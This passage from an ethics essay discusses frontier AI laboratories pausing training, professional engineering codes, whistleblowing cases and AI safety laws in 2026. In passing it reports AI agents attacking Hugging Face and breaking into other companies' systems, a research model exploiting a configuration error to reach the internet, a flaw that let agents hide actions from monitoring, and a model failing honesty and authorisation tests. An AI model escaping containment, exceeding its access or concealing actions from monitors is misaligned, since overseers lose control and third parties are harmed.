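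The signatories asked for the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This is close to what Laboratories A and B owe each other and the public, which is a serious attempt to make joint restraint possible, though critics may find it timid. Signing took little courage once the employers had approved, unlike publishing the employees' warning in 2024. A researcher who agrees with the statement and stays in capability work because of the race would therefore need a reason not to sign it.

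In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would never slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Three months later, Musk publicly supported Amodei's call to pace development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Giansiracusa may yet be right, since Musk can support a slowdown without slowing down. Still, laboratories that justify their conduct by saying a rival would never slow down should check whether the rival's position has changed.

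### The step that Anthropic took alone

Amodei made that call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the agents' attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly controlled group of models might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

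He proposed three steps. First, laboratories would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for others to act.

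This was a well-chosen first step. Embedded evaluators don't slow a company much, so Anthropic lost little by acting alone. They also address trust, because laboratories can hardly keep an agreement to wait if they can't tell whether the others are waiting. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too, and a rival copying a precaution is strong evidence against the claim that restraint achieves nothing.

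The governments were less helpful. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

The laboratories have only partly kept their promises about evaluators. Mowshowitz says that they are letting evaluators in but withholding the full access of an employee to protect trade secrets. The evaluators have still produced information that outsiders lacked. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding suggests that the call for a slower pace had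 not yet slowed the company down.

### OpenAI stops and starts again

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced it to pause training. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company had cut off internet access and set teams of agents to look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, disclosed further weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

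In late September OpenAI also called off the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within the limits users had authorised. Nearly two months later, in mid-November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

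In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost, but it had not dropped out of the race, since it claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most powerful model in Anthropic's Fable series on a test of professional work. One case can't show that laboratories can always stay competitive after a delay, but it should make people less willing to assume that a delay of a few weeks would put a laboratory out of the race.

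### Anthropic's six weeks

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety, security and related teams and that more than a hundred others were following, although smaller experiments continued. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that, as a further experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

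Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* disagrees because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and the company decides for itself when it is ready. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November.

The share price isn't clear evidence of a sacrifice either. It rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but the company was also joining a major stock index that day, which required some funds to buy its shares. Tech Trenches does accept that there was a delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

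### Can a company make a sacrifice?

Unlike a soldier who throws himself on a grenade and gives up his own life, a chief executive who delays a model puts most of the loss on investors and on staff who own shares. Milton Friedman complained in 1970 that managers who pursue social aims at the expense of profit are spending other people's money. On this view, an executive whose company does more than it must is like a trustee who has no right to give a child's inheritance to charity, even if the gift would do good.

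Friedman's complaint doesn't apply to duties. A trustee must pay an estate's debts even though the money belongs to a child, and shareholders have no right to profits that a company can make only by endangering strangers. If Anthropic or OpenAI has a duty to test a model or hold it back, its executives don't need the investors' permission to do so.

The complaint has some force for optional efforts, but investors can agree to them in advance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. People who bought shares after reading that can't say that Amodei gave away their money without asking. So a laboratory can go beyond its duty if the people who bear the loss have accepted that it may. It is less clear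 how much admiration anyone deserves, because each investor gives up little and most would have preferred not to.

A company's loss is also spread across its shareholders, which makes it harder for the company to argue that restraint costs too much. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. A delay that cost it $2 billion would have taken about 0.2 per cent from the value of each share. That is a far smaller sacrifice than losing two arms, or than the 85 per cent of his family's wealth that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. A small company has a stronger case if a delay might bankrupt it and put its whole staff out of work.

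### Must a laboratory delay while its rivals press on?

A laboratory must delay a release when it has credible evidence that the model could do serious harm and the delay would let it reduce the danger. OpenAI had such evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably keep to what users had authorised, and the company's agents had broken into other people's systems two months before. OpenAI therefore had a duty to hold the model back, even if every competitor had released something new that week. It also had a duty to stop training in September until it could contain its models, just as a factory must stop a leak. OpenAI deserves some credit, since people can earn praise for doing a hard duty, but neither step went beyond what it owed the public.

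Delay becomes optional once a laboratory has met its duty of care. Suppose a model has passed demanding tests, outside evaluators agree with the results, and waiting two more months would only slightly reduce a small remaining risk. The laboratory may then release the model, or offer to wait if its rivals will. Waiting alone, with its investors' agreement, is supererogatory.

Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to classify, partly because it postpones training rather than a release. Amodei presents it as a higher standard that the company chose for itself. But he had written in September that badly controlled agents might soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If six weeks of work lowered the chance of a $300 billion disaster by even one percentage point, it would prevent $3 billion in expected damage. Anyone who believes his warning should therefore conclude that much of this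 work was a duty, while those who think it exaggerated can regard the delay as generous, though perhaps not very useful.

A laboratory that releases a model early because of its rivals should say so publicly, state the risk it is accepting, and support a rule that would make everyone wait. If it opposes such a rule, it is helping to create the pressure it uses as an excuse.

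## What do professional codes and laws already require?

Engineers and computer scientists had written rules about dangerous work long before frontier laboratories existed, and legislators have since passed laws for the companies that build the most capable models. These rules show what people with long experience of dangerous work have required of professionals and what they have left optional, and some carry penalties for violations. They can't settle what researchers owe to others, since a code may leave out a real duty or impose a pointless one.

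### Shall, should and strive

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is the easiest to interpret because it uses "shall" for its rules. Engineers shall take on only work they are qualified to do, and shall include all relevant information in their reports. If someone overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, they shall notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If a client insists on plans that fall below engineering standards, engineers shall refuse to sign, notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. An AI evaluator who followed these rules would meet most of her job's duties of competence and honesty.

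Engineers also "shall at all times strive to serve the public interest", which obliges them to try but not to succeed. They "are encouraged to" give careers advice, take part in civic affairs and follow the principles of sustainable development, but an engineer who does none of this breaks no rule. The verbs are a better guide to what is required than the headings, because the ban on signing substandard plans appears between two of these encouragements. Under one clause, engineers "shall" continue their professional development and "should" keep up to date by taking courses, reading and going to meetings. This is close to an imperfect duty, which requires an end but leaves some choice of means.

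The most famous rule in the code is that engineers shall "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public. Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* interprets this as a rule about how engineers reason. This is more sensible than a literal reading, which would forbid every bridge because any bridge might fall down. Engineers must give the public's welfare priority over the company's interests, just as a doctor choosing a treatment should think of her patient's health and not the hospital's finances.

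Members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists, may face a penalty for ignoring its 2018 code, even though the code mostly uses "should", which sounds optional. According to its preamble, the code is meant both to "inspire and guide" computing professionals and to serve as a basis for remediation when they violate it. The code also obliges professionals to report any signs of risks that might result in harm. If their leaders do nothing, whistleblowing "may be necessary", but the code warns that misguided reports can do harm too. Members must therefore report risks, but the code leaves them to judge whether to do so outside their organisation.

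Two other provisions apply directly to frontier models. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) quotes a rule that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals must reassess them frequently or the system "should not be deployed". Nobody can reliably predict the future risks of any frontier model, so the rule covers all of them, and it contains no exception for a laboratory whose rivals are about to release something similar. The code also requires professionals to ensure that someone develops standards of care where none exist. No single researcher can do this, so the duty makes most sense as one shared by the whole profession.

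Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) "agree" to their code, so it binds them partly as a promise. They agree to hold public safety paramount but only "to strive to comply" with ethical design. They also agree, in the words of the code's earlier version, to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". This duty is broad because almost any powerful technology might endanger somebody. The clause does not specify whom the member must tell, so promptly telling a manager would arguably satisfy it, unless the manager ignored the message.

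Many AI researchers belong to none of these bodies, but most want to publish at the main machine-learning conferences, which set their own rules. For its 2025 meeting, NeurIPS required authors to complete a checklist and rejected papers that lacked one. Authors had to say, among other things, whether they had discussed harmful uses of their work and described safeguards for releasing a risky model. They could answer "no" if they gave a reason, so they had to consider these precautions but did not have to take them. In 2025, ICML required a statement about the work's impact on society and supplied a standard sentence for authors who had nothing particular to report. ICLR requires all participants to follow its code of ethics but only encourages authors to add an ethics statement.

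| Rules | Mandatory | Encouraged or left to judgement | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Report danger to life or property when overruled; refuse to sign substandard plans | Civic work, careers advice, sustainable development | A state board, applying its own rules, can revoke a licence |
| ACM | Report signs of risk; reassess unpredictable systems or keep them out of use | Whistleblowing; volunteer work | Expulsion |
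| IEEE | Disclose dangers promptly | Ethical design, which members strive for | Expulsion |
| Conferences | Checklist (NeurIPS), impact statement (ICML), code of ethics (ICLR) | Separate ethics statement (ICLR) | Rejection of the paper |

### No licence to lose

A lawyer who steals from clients can lose the right to practise law. AI research has no equivalent penalty because nobody needs a licence to train a model, so a researcher expelled from the ACM could keep working at a frontier laboratory.

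The ACM's August 2022 enforcement procedures cover only its members. A complainant normally has 180 days from the violation to file a complaint. If the association upholds it, it can admonish the member by letter, bar them from conferences or from publishing in its journals, or suspend or expel them. A member who contests the decision can have a hearing before the association's council, where any penalty needs the votes of three-quarters of the council's members. The association may also decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the matter, which might be true of many complaints about conduct inside a laboratory.

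The ACM has seldom used its heavier penalties. Don Gotterbarn, who worked on the 2018 code, told Xconomy that the association had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code of 1992, but that "it didn't happen a lot". He said the aim now was to talk with the people and companies involved and help them repair any harm. This approach may change more minds than a few expulsions would, but it gives little protection against someone who doesn't want to talk.

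A ban on publishing would hurt an academic more than losing her ACM membership. But independent foundations, not the ACM, run NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A conference can also only reject papers that people submit, so a laboratory that keeps its most dangerous work secret never has to fill in the checklist. Dismissal is the strongest sanction most AI researchers face. It works well against a careless employee, but because the employer controls it, it works badly when the employer is at fault.

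The AI researcher's position is much like that of most engineers. *Above and beyond* (Chance, Lawlor and colleagues, 2021) reports that anyone in Britain may call themselves an engineer, and that only about 5 per cent of British engineers hold chartered status, the profession's main qualification. A few safety-related jobs there are reserved for approved people. American states license engineers, but many who work for manufacturers don't need a licence. However, a licensed engineer must sign certain plans before anyone can build from them, and AI has no equivalent requirement.

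### When does a right to speak become a duty?

The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, a panel of experienced engineers, applies the code to particular cases. Its rulings are educational guidance, not law. They are useful here because the board has decided many times whether an engineer was obliged to report something or only permitted to.

In NSPE Case 82-5 (1982), an engineer at a large defence company reviewed subcontractors' work. He told his managers that one subcontractor's plans would cause excessive cost and delay, and urged them to have the work redesigned. They refused. After more memos, the company put a critical note in his file, placed him on three months' probation and threatened to dismiss him. He asked the board whether he had to keep objecting or report the matter to the authorities.

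The board decided that he had no ethical obligation to do either, but had "an ethical right to do so as a matter of personal conscience". The code requires engineers to withdraw and report only when there is a danger to the public, and he had complained about wasted money. The board thought it too narrow to consider only danger, because public spending also affects the public's welfare, but it would not announce a general duty to blow the whistle in such cases. It also warned that an engineer who did so might well lose his job. The decision comes close to calling his campaign supererogatory, although the board spoke only of a right, and having a right to do something doesn't make it admirable.

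The board's rulings are quite different when people may get hurt. NSPE's *Protecting Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* (2022) summarises three of them:

- In Case 76-4, an engineer found that a client's discharge would pollute water beyond the legal standard. The client paid him off, told him not to write a report, and then presented data at a public hearing showing that it met the standard.
- In Case 90-5, a landlord's lawyer hired an engineer for a lawsuit about minor defects. The engineer discovered structural faults that he thought put the tenants in immediate danger, and the lawyer told him to keep quiet.
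- In Case 17-3, an engineer had only to say whether a beam could be used again after a fire. He found that it had always been far too light for its load, and that other houses nearby probably had the same fault.

The board held that each engineer had a clear duty to report. In Case 90-5, the engineer had to tell the tenants and the authorities despite the lawyer's instructions, because the duty to protect the public came before the duty of confidentiality. In Case 17-3, the engineer had to warn homeowners who had never hired the engineer.

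These cases differ from Case 82-5 in the harm at stake. The size of the sacrifice doesn't explain the difference, because an engineer who defies a client may lose just as much as one who defies a manager, and the board didn't excuse him. Unlike De George's fifth condition, the rulings as summarised don't require strong evidence that the warning will work before the duty applies. They support a fairly strict standard for AI, under which an evaluator whose contract covers only hacking can't ignore her discovery that a model gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent.

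The 2022 case, number 21-10, limits that duty. A homeowner hired an engineer to design a retaining wall. While storing equipment in the unheated garage, the engineer noticed that a builder had run the pipes for a new sprinkler system through it, where they could freeze. The board held that the engineer must warn the homeowner in writing if she reasonably believed that the pipes would probably burst and do serious damage, or that the sprinklers would stop working. The engineer did not have to investigate further or suggest a remedy.

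This is a good place to draw the line, at least for someone who comes across a danger outside her own job. A written warning takes a few minutes and passes the problem to somebody who can deal with it, while redesigning the pipes would be a favour. The test of reasonable belief is also easier to apply to AI than a demand for proof, because a researcher who notices that a colleague's agents can reach the internet usually can't prove that they will misuse the connection. But if the danger is serious and nobody responds, one message may not be enough. NSPE's board considered a case in which a building might collapse under heavy snow, and a town official had promised to look into it but then did nothing. The board remarked that how far the duty reaches depends on the facts.

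In 2016, Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, discussed a similar limit using a court case. An engineer supervising sewer construction saw men working in a 13-foot-deep trench with unsupported sides. He knew the ground had collapsed before and could see water gathering at the bottom, but he did nothing. Later that day the trench caved in and killed a worker. The court held his firm liable because he could foresee the danger and had the authority to stop the work.

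Hoke then supposes that the engineer had no authority over the site and was there on other business. He would probably have no legal duty to act, and speaking up might even be legally risky, since a court could decide that he had taken on responsibility for the problem. But Hoke holds that the code would still require him to act. This supports the view that the speech researcher who finds a missing safety result in a shared folder has a duty to report it, even though she had no part in the work. It also shows that a lawyer's advice to stay out of something can be legally sound but ethically wrong.

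### What the law makes compulsory

By December 2026, several legislatures had made some safety efforts legal duties, mostly for the largest developers, though the efforts they required differed.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

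The law's most important provision requires a company to comply with its own framework. A company that publishes a promise to test each model for hacking ability and then skips the test has broken the law. But the law doesn't specify which tests a company must run or how much risk is too much, and a company may still rewrite its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. People who relied on a safeguard need to know before the company drops it, so the company's duty to them goes beyond what the law requires.

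SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. If agents broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, the developer might therefore not have to report it under SB 53, unless the agents had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The developer would still owe the other company a warning, even if no report was required.

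New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Most of it was not yet in force in December 2026. According to WXXI News, in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have to register from November. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315, so a laboratory may have to satisfy several states at once.

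The European Union's AI Act regulates testing more directly. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

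A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet these duties. It covers safety frameworks, outside evaluation and a decision before release on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it has done so. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed other parts of the Act, which concern high-risk uses of AI such as in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

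| Law | Who must comply | Main compulsory efforts | Whistleblowers it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, chiefly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it; publish risk assessments; report incidents | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours | No new protection; general state labour law applies |
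| EU, AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Workers, including contractors and former staff |

None of these laws requires a laboratory to wait because its rivals are racing, or excuses it from testing for that reason. They also don't require anyone to move into safety research or to resign.

### Whom the law protects and whom it binds

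SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules give employees part of what "A Right to Warn" called for in 2024.

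The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes the evaluator whose laboratory left a dangerous result out of its safety report. If she has reasonable cause to believe that the report misleads the public about a catastrophic risk, the company may not dismiss her for taking it to the attorney general. If she went to a newspaper instead, or if the speech researcher had found the same result, they would have to rely on California's general labour law, under which protection is much less certain. Contractors, who may have the most to lose, are also outside the special protection.

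European law is more generous to whistleblowers. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and they can report to a public authority without complaining to the company first. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent or manifest. This is a better rule than De George's demand that an engineer first exhaust every internal channel.

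All of these laws permit employees to report a danger but don't require it, even when the employee has a moral duty to speak. In the NSPE board's terms, they create a right but not a duty. This is probably wise, because a legal duty would punish a junior employee who was too frightened to speak along with the managers who frightened her. It might also lead to many trivial reports from people anxious to protect themselves.

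Most legal duties fall on companies, whereas the NSPE code applies to individuals and requires that professional services "be performed by real persons." In AI, the professional codes bind individual researchers but provide little means of penalizing them. The new laws allow heavy fines, but only on the company and not on the engineer who left the network open. A fined company can discipline her or give her more time to check the settings, and the law does little to ensure that it gives her more time.

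### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

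A company that signs a public pledge has a pro tanto duty to keep it, just as OpenAI had a duty to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. But that example also shows why people want more than a moral duty. If one of the six companies in the accord appointed an auditor unwilling to challenge it, the company would face only criticism. Europe's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but a company that declines to sign it must still obey the EU AI Act. A company could leave the accord at any time, and in the United States it would then have only state laws to obey.

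### What practitioners think they must do

Rules have little effect if the people they cover don't think of them as duties. Chance and colleagues examined this in civil engineering, asking which efforts are things an engineer "must do" and which merely "would be good to do". They went back to interviews from early 2019 with nine engineers in London. The interviewers had asked the engineers to describe a recent decision related to "global responsibility", as each engineer defined it, but had not asked them which efforts were required and which were optional.

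Five of the nine brought up construction workers' health and safety unprompted, while only two mentioned ethics. They did not think cost could override workers' safety. One engineer's company had banned vibrating hand tools and a type of dumper truck that tends to overturn, and it lost contracts to competitors that still used them. He did not describe this as a sacrifice or a dilemma. "It's not a decision," he said. "That is our procedure."

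The engineers were far less sure of themselves in other situations. One discovered that the timber in a building advertised as sustainable had come from the other side of the world and undergone harsh chemical treatment. Her manager already knew, and nobody corrected the claim. Another realised that her employer was steering work to favoured firms and helping clients win environmental certificates for features they had never installed. Her colleagues also knew but made excuses, and she left. At least three of the nine had seen foul play or corruption, and they mainly responded by changing jobs or opting out of the work.

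Chance and colleagues conclude that without clear mandates, engineers are likely to regard ethical efforts as supererogatory. They add that what counts as duty can change, since British engineers once thought that refusing gifts and kickbacks went beyond duty but now expect it of one another. The conclusion is plausible, but interviews with nine engineers can't establish it. The nine volunteered through the charity Engineers Without Borders UK, and nearly all had chartered status or were working towards it, so they were probably more conscientious than most. The interviews also don't show whether clear rules created the sense of duty or resulted from it.

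AI developers seem to have even less guidance. Of 40 interviewed in 2022, 15 said they had taken or would take an ethical dilemma to colleagues, and 11 to managers. Nine had nowhere to take one, and none mentioned consulting a code of ethics. Four had known what was right but felt unable to do it, and three of those had left their team or company, much like the engineers in London.

Larger surveys show broad support for safety work, but they rarely measure what researchers think they personally owe. A researcher can want the field to prioritise safety more and still think the work is somebody else's job. Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Sixty-eight per cent thought the field should give AI safety a higher priority, and 59 per cent thought institutions should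 review research for possible harms before publication. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and about 70 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), bears more directly on the question of duty. In it, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals may seek the same means, such as money or protection from being switched off. Many of the experts who thought researchers should be concerned had therefore not heard of one of the main arguments for expecting a catastrophe.

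## Should professional norms demand the minimum or the ideal?

A profession may be right to demand less of a researcher than she morally owes, or to demand more. A junior evaluator may have a moral duty to tell a regulator about a hidden danger, but her professional body can still be right not to expel her for keeping quiet, since outsiders can't easily judge how much she stood to lose. The example of Laboratories A and B shows why a profession might demand more. Neither laboratory had a duty to delay its model alone, but a rule that made both wait would double each laboratory's profit and save 200 lives on average. Once both are obeying the rule, neither can use the other's conduct as an excuse for releasing early.

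Anyone who drafts a professional code must therefore think about how people will behave under two kinds of rule. Breaching a minimum standard is misconduct and may bring a sanction. An aspirational standard describes good practice, and falling short of it is not misconduct.

### Grammar and style

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller drew a well-known distinction between the morality of duty and the morality of aspiration. The morality of duty starts with the minimum rules people need to live together, such as those against killing and fraud, while the morality of aspiration starts with the best a person can achieve. Fuller borrowed a comparison from Adam Smith, who likened duty to grammar and excellence to fine writing. A teacher can mark a misplaced verb as an error but can't fail a pupil for not being a great writer.

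Fuller imagined a scale that runs from the most basic duties to the highest excellence, with a pointer marking where duty stops. If the pointer is too high, compulsion stifles experiment and spontaneity. If it is too low, people begin to weigh their obligations against their private ideals, and a poet may throw his wife into the river because he writes better without her. Fuller also noted that people can recognise what is plainly unjust without agreeing on what perfect justice would be.

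Whitbeck makes a similar point about engineering design, where a problem rarely has one correct solution but some solutions are clearly unacceptable. She also distinguishes rules, which specify acts, from responsibilities, which specify ends. Anyone can check whether an engineer took a bribe, but deciding whether the engineer did enough to keep the public safe takes expert judgement. Minimum standards work best as rules, but a code containing only rules would omit most of what good engineers do.

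In later editions of their textbook *Engineering Ethics*, Charles Harris, Michael Pritchard and Michael Rabins described three attitudes an engineer can take to her responsibilities. A minimalist follows standard procedures and her contract, and mostly wants to stay out of trouble. Pritchard (1992), in *Teaching Engineering Ethics*, quotes a young engineer who expressed this attitude: "All I know is that I do what I'm told." An engineer who takes reasonable care also looks for harm that the procedures would miss. An engineer who does good works goes beyond what anyone could demand of her.

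Pritchard (2024), in *My Academic Engagement With Engineering Ethics*, gives an example of good works at a small Denver firm that made safety belts for window cleaners. The belts easily met the legal standard, but the cleaners often took them off when nobody was looking, and some had accidents. The head engineer worked evenings and weekends without extra pay on a belt that would let the cleaners move their scaffolding faster, so they would have less reason to take it off. He was the last engineer Pritchard interviewed for a project, and all the earlier ones had talked about wrongdoing or the pressure to commit it. Pritchard wondered whether the word "ethics" had led them to think only of misconduct.

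Praise is an unreliable guide to which acts are good works. Pritchard also admires William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the Citicorp tower in New York, who discovered in 1978 that a strong wind might bring down the finished building. He told the owners, and workers strengthened it. Telling them took courage, but he surely owed it to the people inside. The public did not learn of the danger until 1995.

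Minimalism is too low a standard for a dangerous profession, because the procedures it requires people to follow may be carelessly written. Michael Davis argued in 2001 that the minimum for engineers is higher than even ordinary reasonable care. This seems right if "ordinary" means the care of an untrained person. A profession must still decide how far above that level to set its minimum.

### Reasons for a modest minimum

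People can obey a rule only if they can tell what would break it, and a vague rule also leads to unfair punishments. Suppose a profession has 10,000 members, 500 of whom are careless, and a panel reviews everyone's conduct. If the rule is to "make AI as safe as possible", the panel might misjudge one member in ten, condemning 450 careless members and 950 careful ones. If the rule is to run a particular test and publish the result, the panel might misjudge only one in a hundred, condemning 495 careless members and 95 careful ones. The share of careful members among those condemned falls from 68 per cent to 16 per cent.

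A profession should also sanction members only for conduct they could fairly have avoided. It can expel someone for falsifying a safety report, because almost anyone can refrain from that. Expelling someone for not resigning would be much harsher, particularly if she has a family to support and a colleague held to the same rule has $20 million in shares.

AI researchers disagree deeply about ethics and the size of the danger. Some care most about people who will live thousands of years from now, while others think human extinction is too remote to worry about. They can still agree that evaluators must not hide results, but a code that required everyone to leave capability research would lose the support of most of the people it needed. Pritchard cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought the general principles of morals were "few and simple", and observes that the long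 NSPE code rests on a handful of them, such as honesty and competence.

A modest minimum leaves room for voluntary good, which Heyd values for its own sake. It also lets people learn from what laboratories choose to do. If opening records to outsiders is optional, for example, recruits and customers learn something from whether a laboratory does it. But this is a weak reason to keep an important precaution optional, since the people at risk would rather have the precaution than the information.

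Professions have also used demanding rules to protect themselves. NSPE's code once banned engineers from competing on price, and the society told the courts that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 and held that the ban broke competition law. Large AI laboratories could similarly favour a rule that only they could afford to follow.

Schmidt (2014), in *Changing the Paradigm for Engineering Ethics*, calls the trend towards more prescriptive engineering standards well-meaning but misguided, and would rather cultivate good character and judgement. He relies on a theory of skill in which novices follow strict rules while experts see what a situation calls for, but he adds that even experts behave like novices in unfamiliar situations. Frontier AI is unfamiliar to everyone, so his theory gives researchers a reason to rely on firm rules until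 they have more experience.

### Reasons for a demanding one

Portrait painters can leave excellence to individual conscience because a bad portrait hurts hardly anyone. But if one careless laboratory could harm millions, the high ideals of other laboratories offer little protection, and the usual penalties for carelessness would come too late.

An optional precaution also gives an advantage to whoever skips it. Suppose four of five laboratories each spend $20 million a year on an independent check of their containment, while the fifth spends the same amount on faster computers. The four may soon question whether the check is worth paying for. Making it compulsory would cost them nothing extra and would remove the fifth's advantage.

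The remaining reason is that a profession's customs may be out of date. The best-known case began in March 1928, when the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for the north, each towing three coal barges. In fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale struck the next day, and each tug lost its last barge. Four other tugs had sheltered behind the breakwater, and three of their captains testified that they had heard weather forecasts by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their captains' own radios, which did not work properly, and the one on the *Montrose* was home-made.

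In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), reports one captain's testimony that 90 per cent of coastal tugs had radios. Many of these sets belonged to the captains, and few owners had supplied them. Coxe thought radio use was so widespread that tug owners had a duty to provide working sets. People often retell the case as one in which hardly any tugs carried radios, which is not what the trial showed.

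Learned Hand heard the appeal, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), and reached the same result for different reasons. He found no general custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios. But he also denied that an industry could set its own standard of care. He reasoned that common practice is usually prudent, but that a whole trade may be slow to adopt new devices, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Since one company had thought radios necessary, he was willing to say it was right and the others were too slack.

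Whitbeck notes that professions claim the right to set their own standards because outsiders can't judge expert work. She considers outside regulation a poor substitute for trustworthy professionals, though sometimes necessary. The tug owners' case shows why it can be needed. Judges who did not know how to steer a tug could still see that a cheap radio would have warned the captains.

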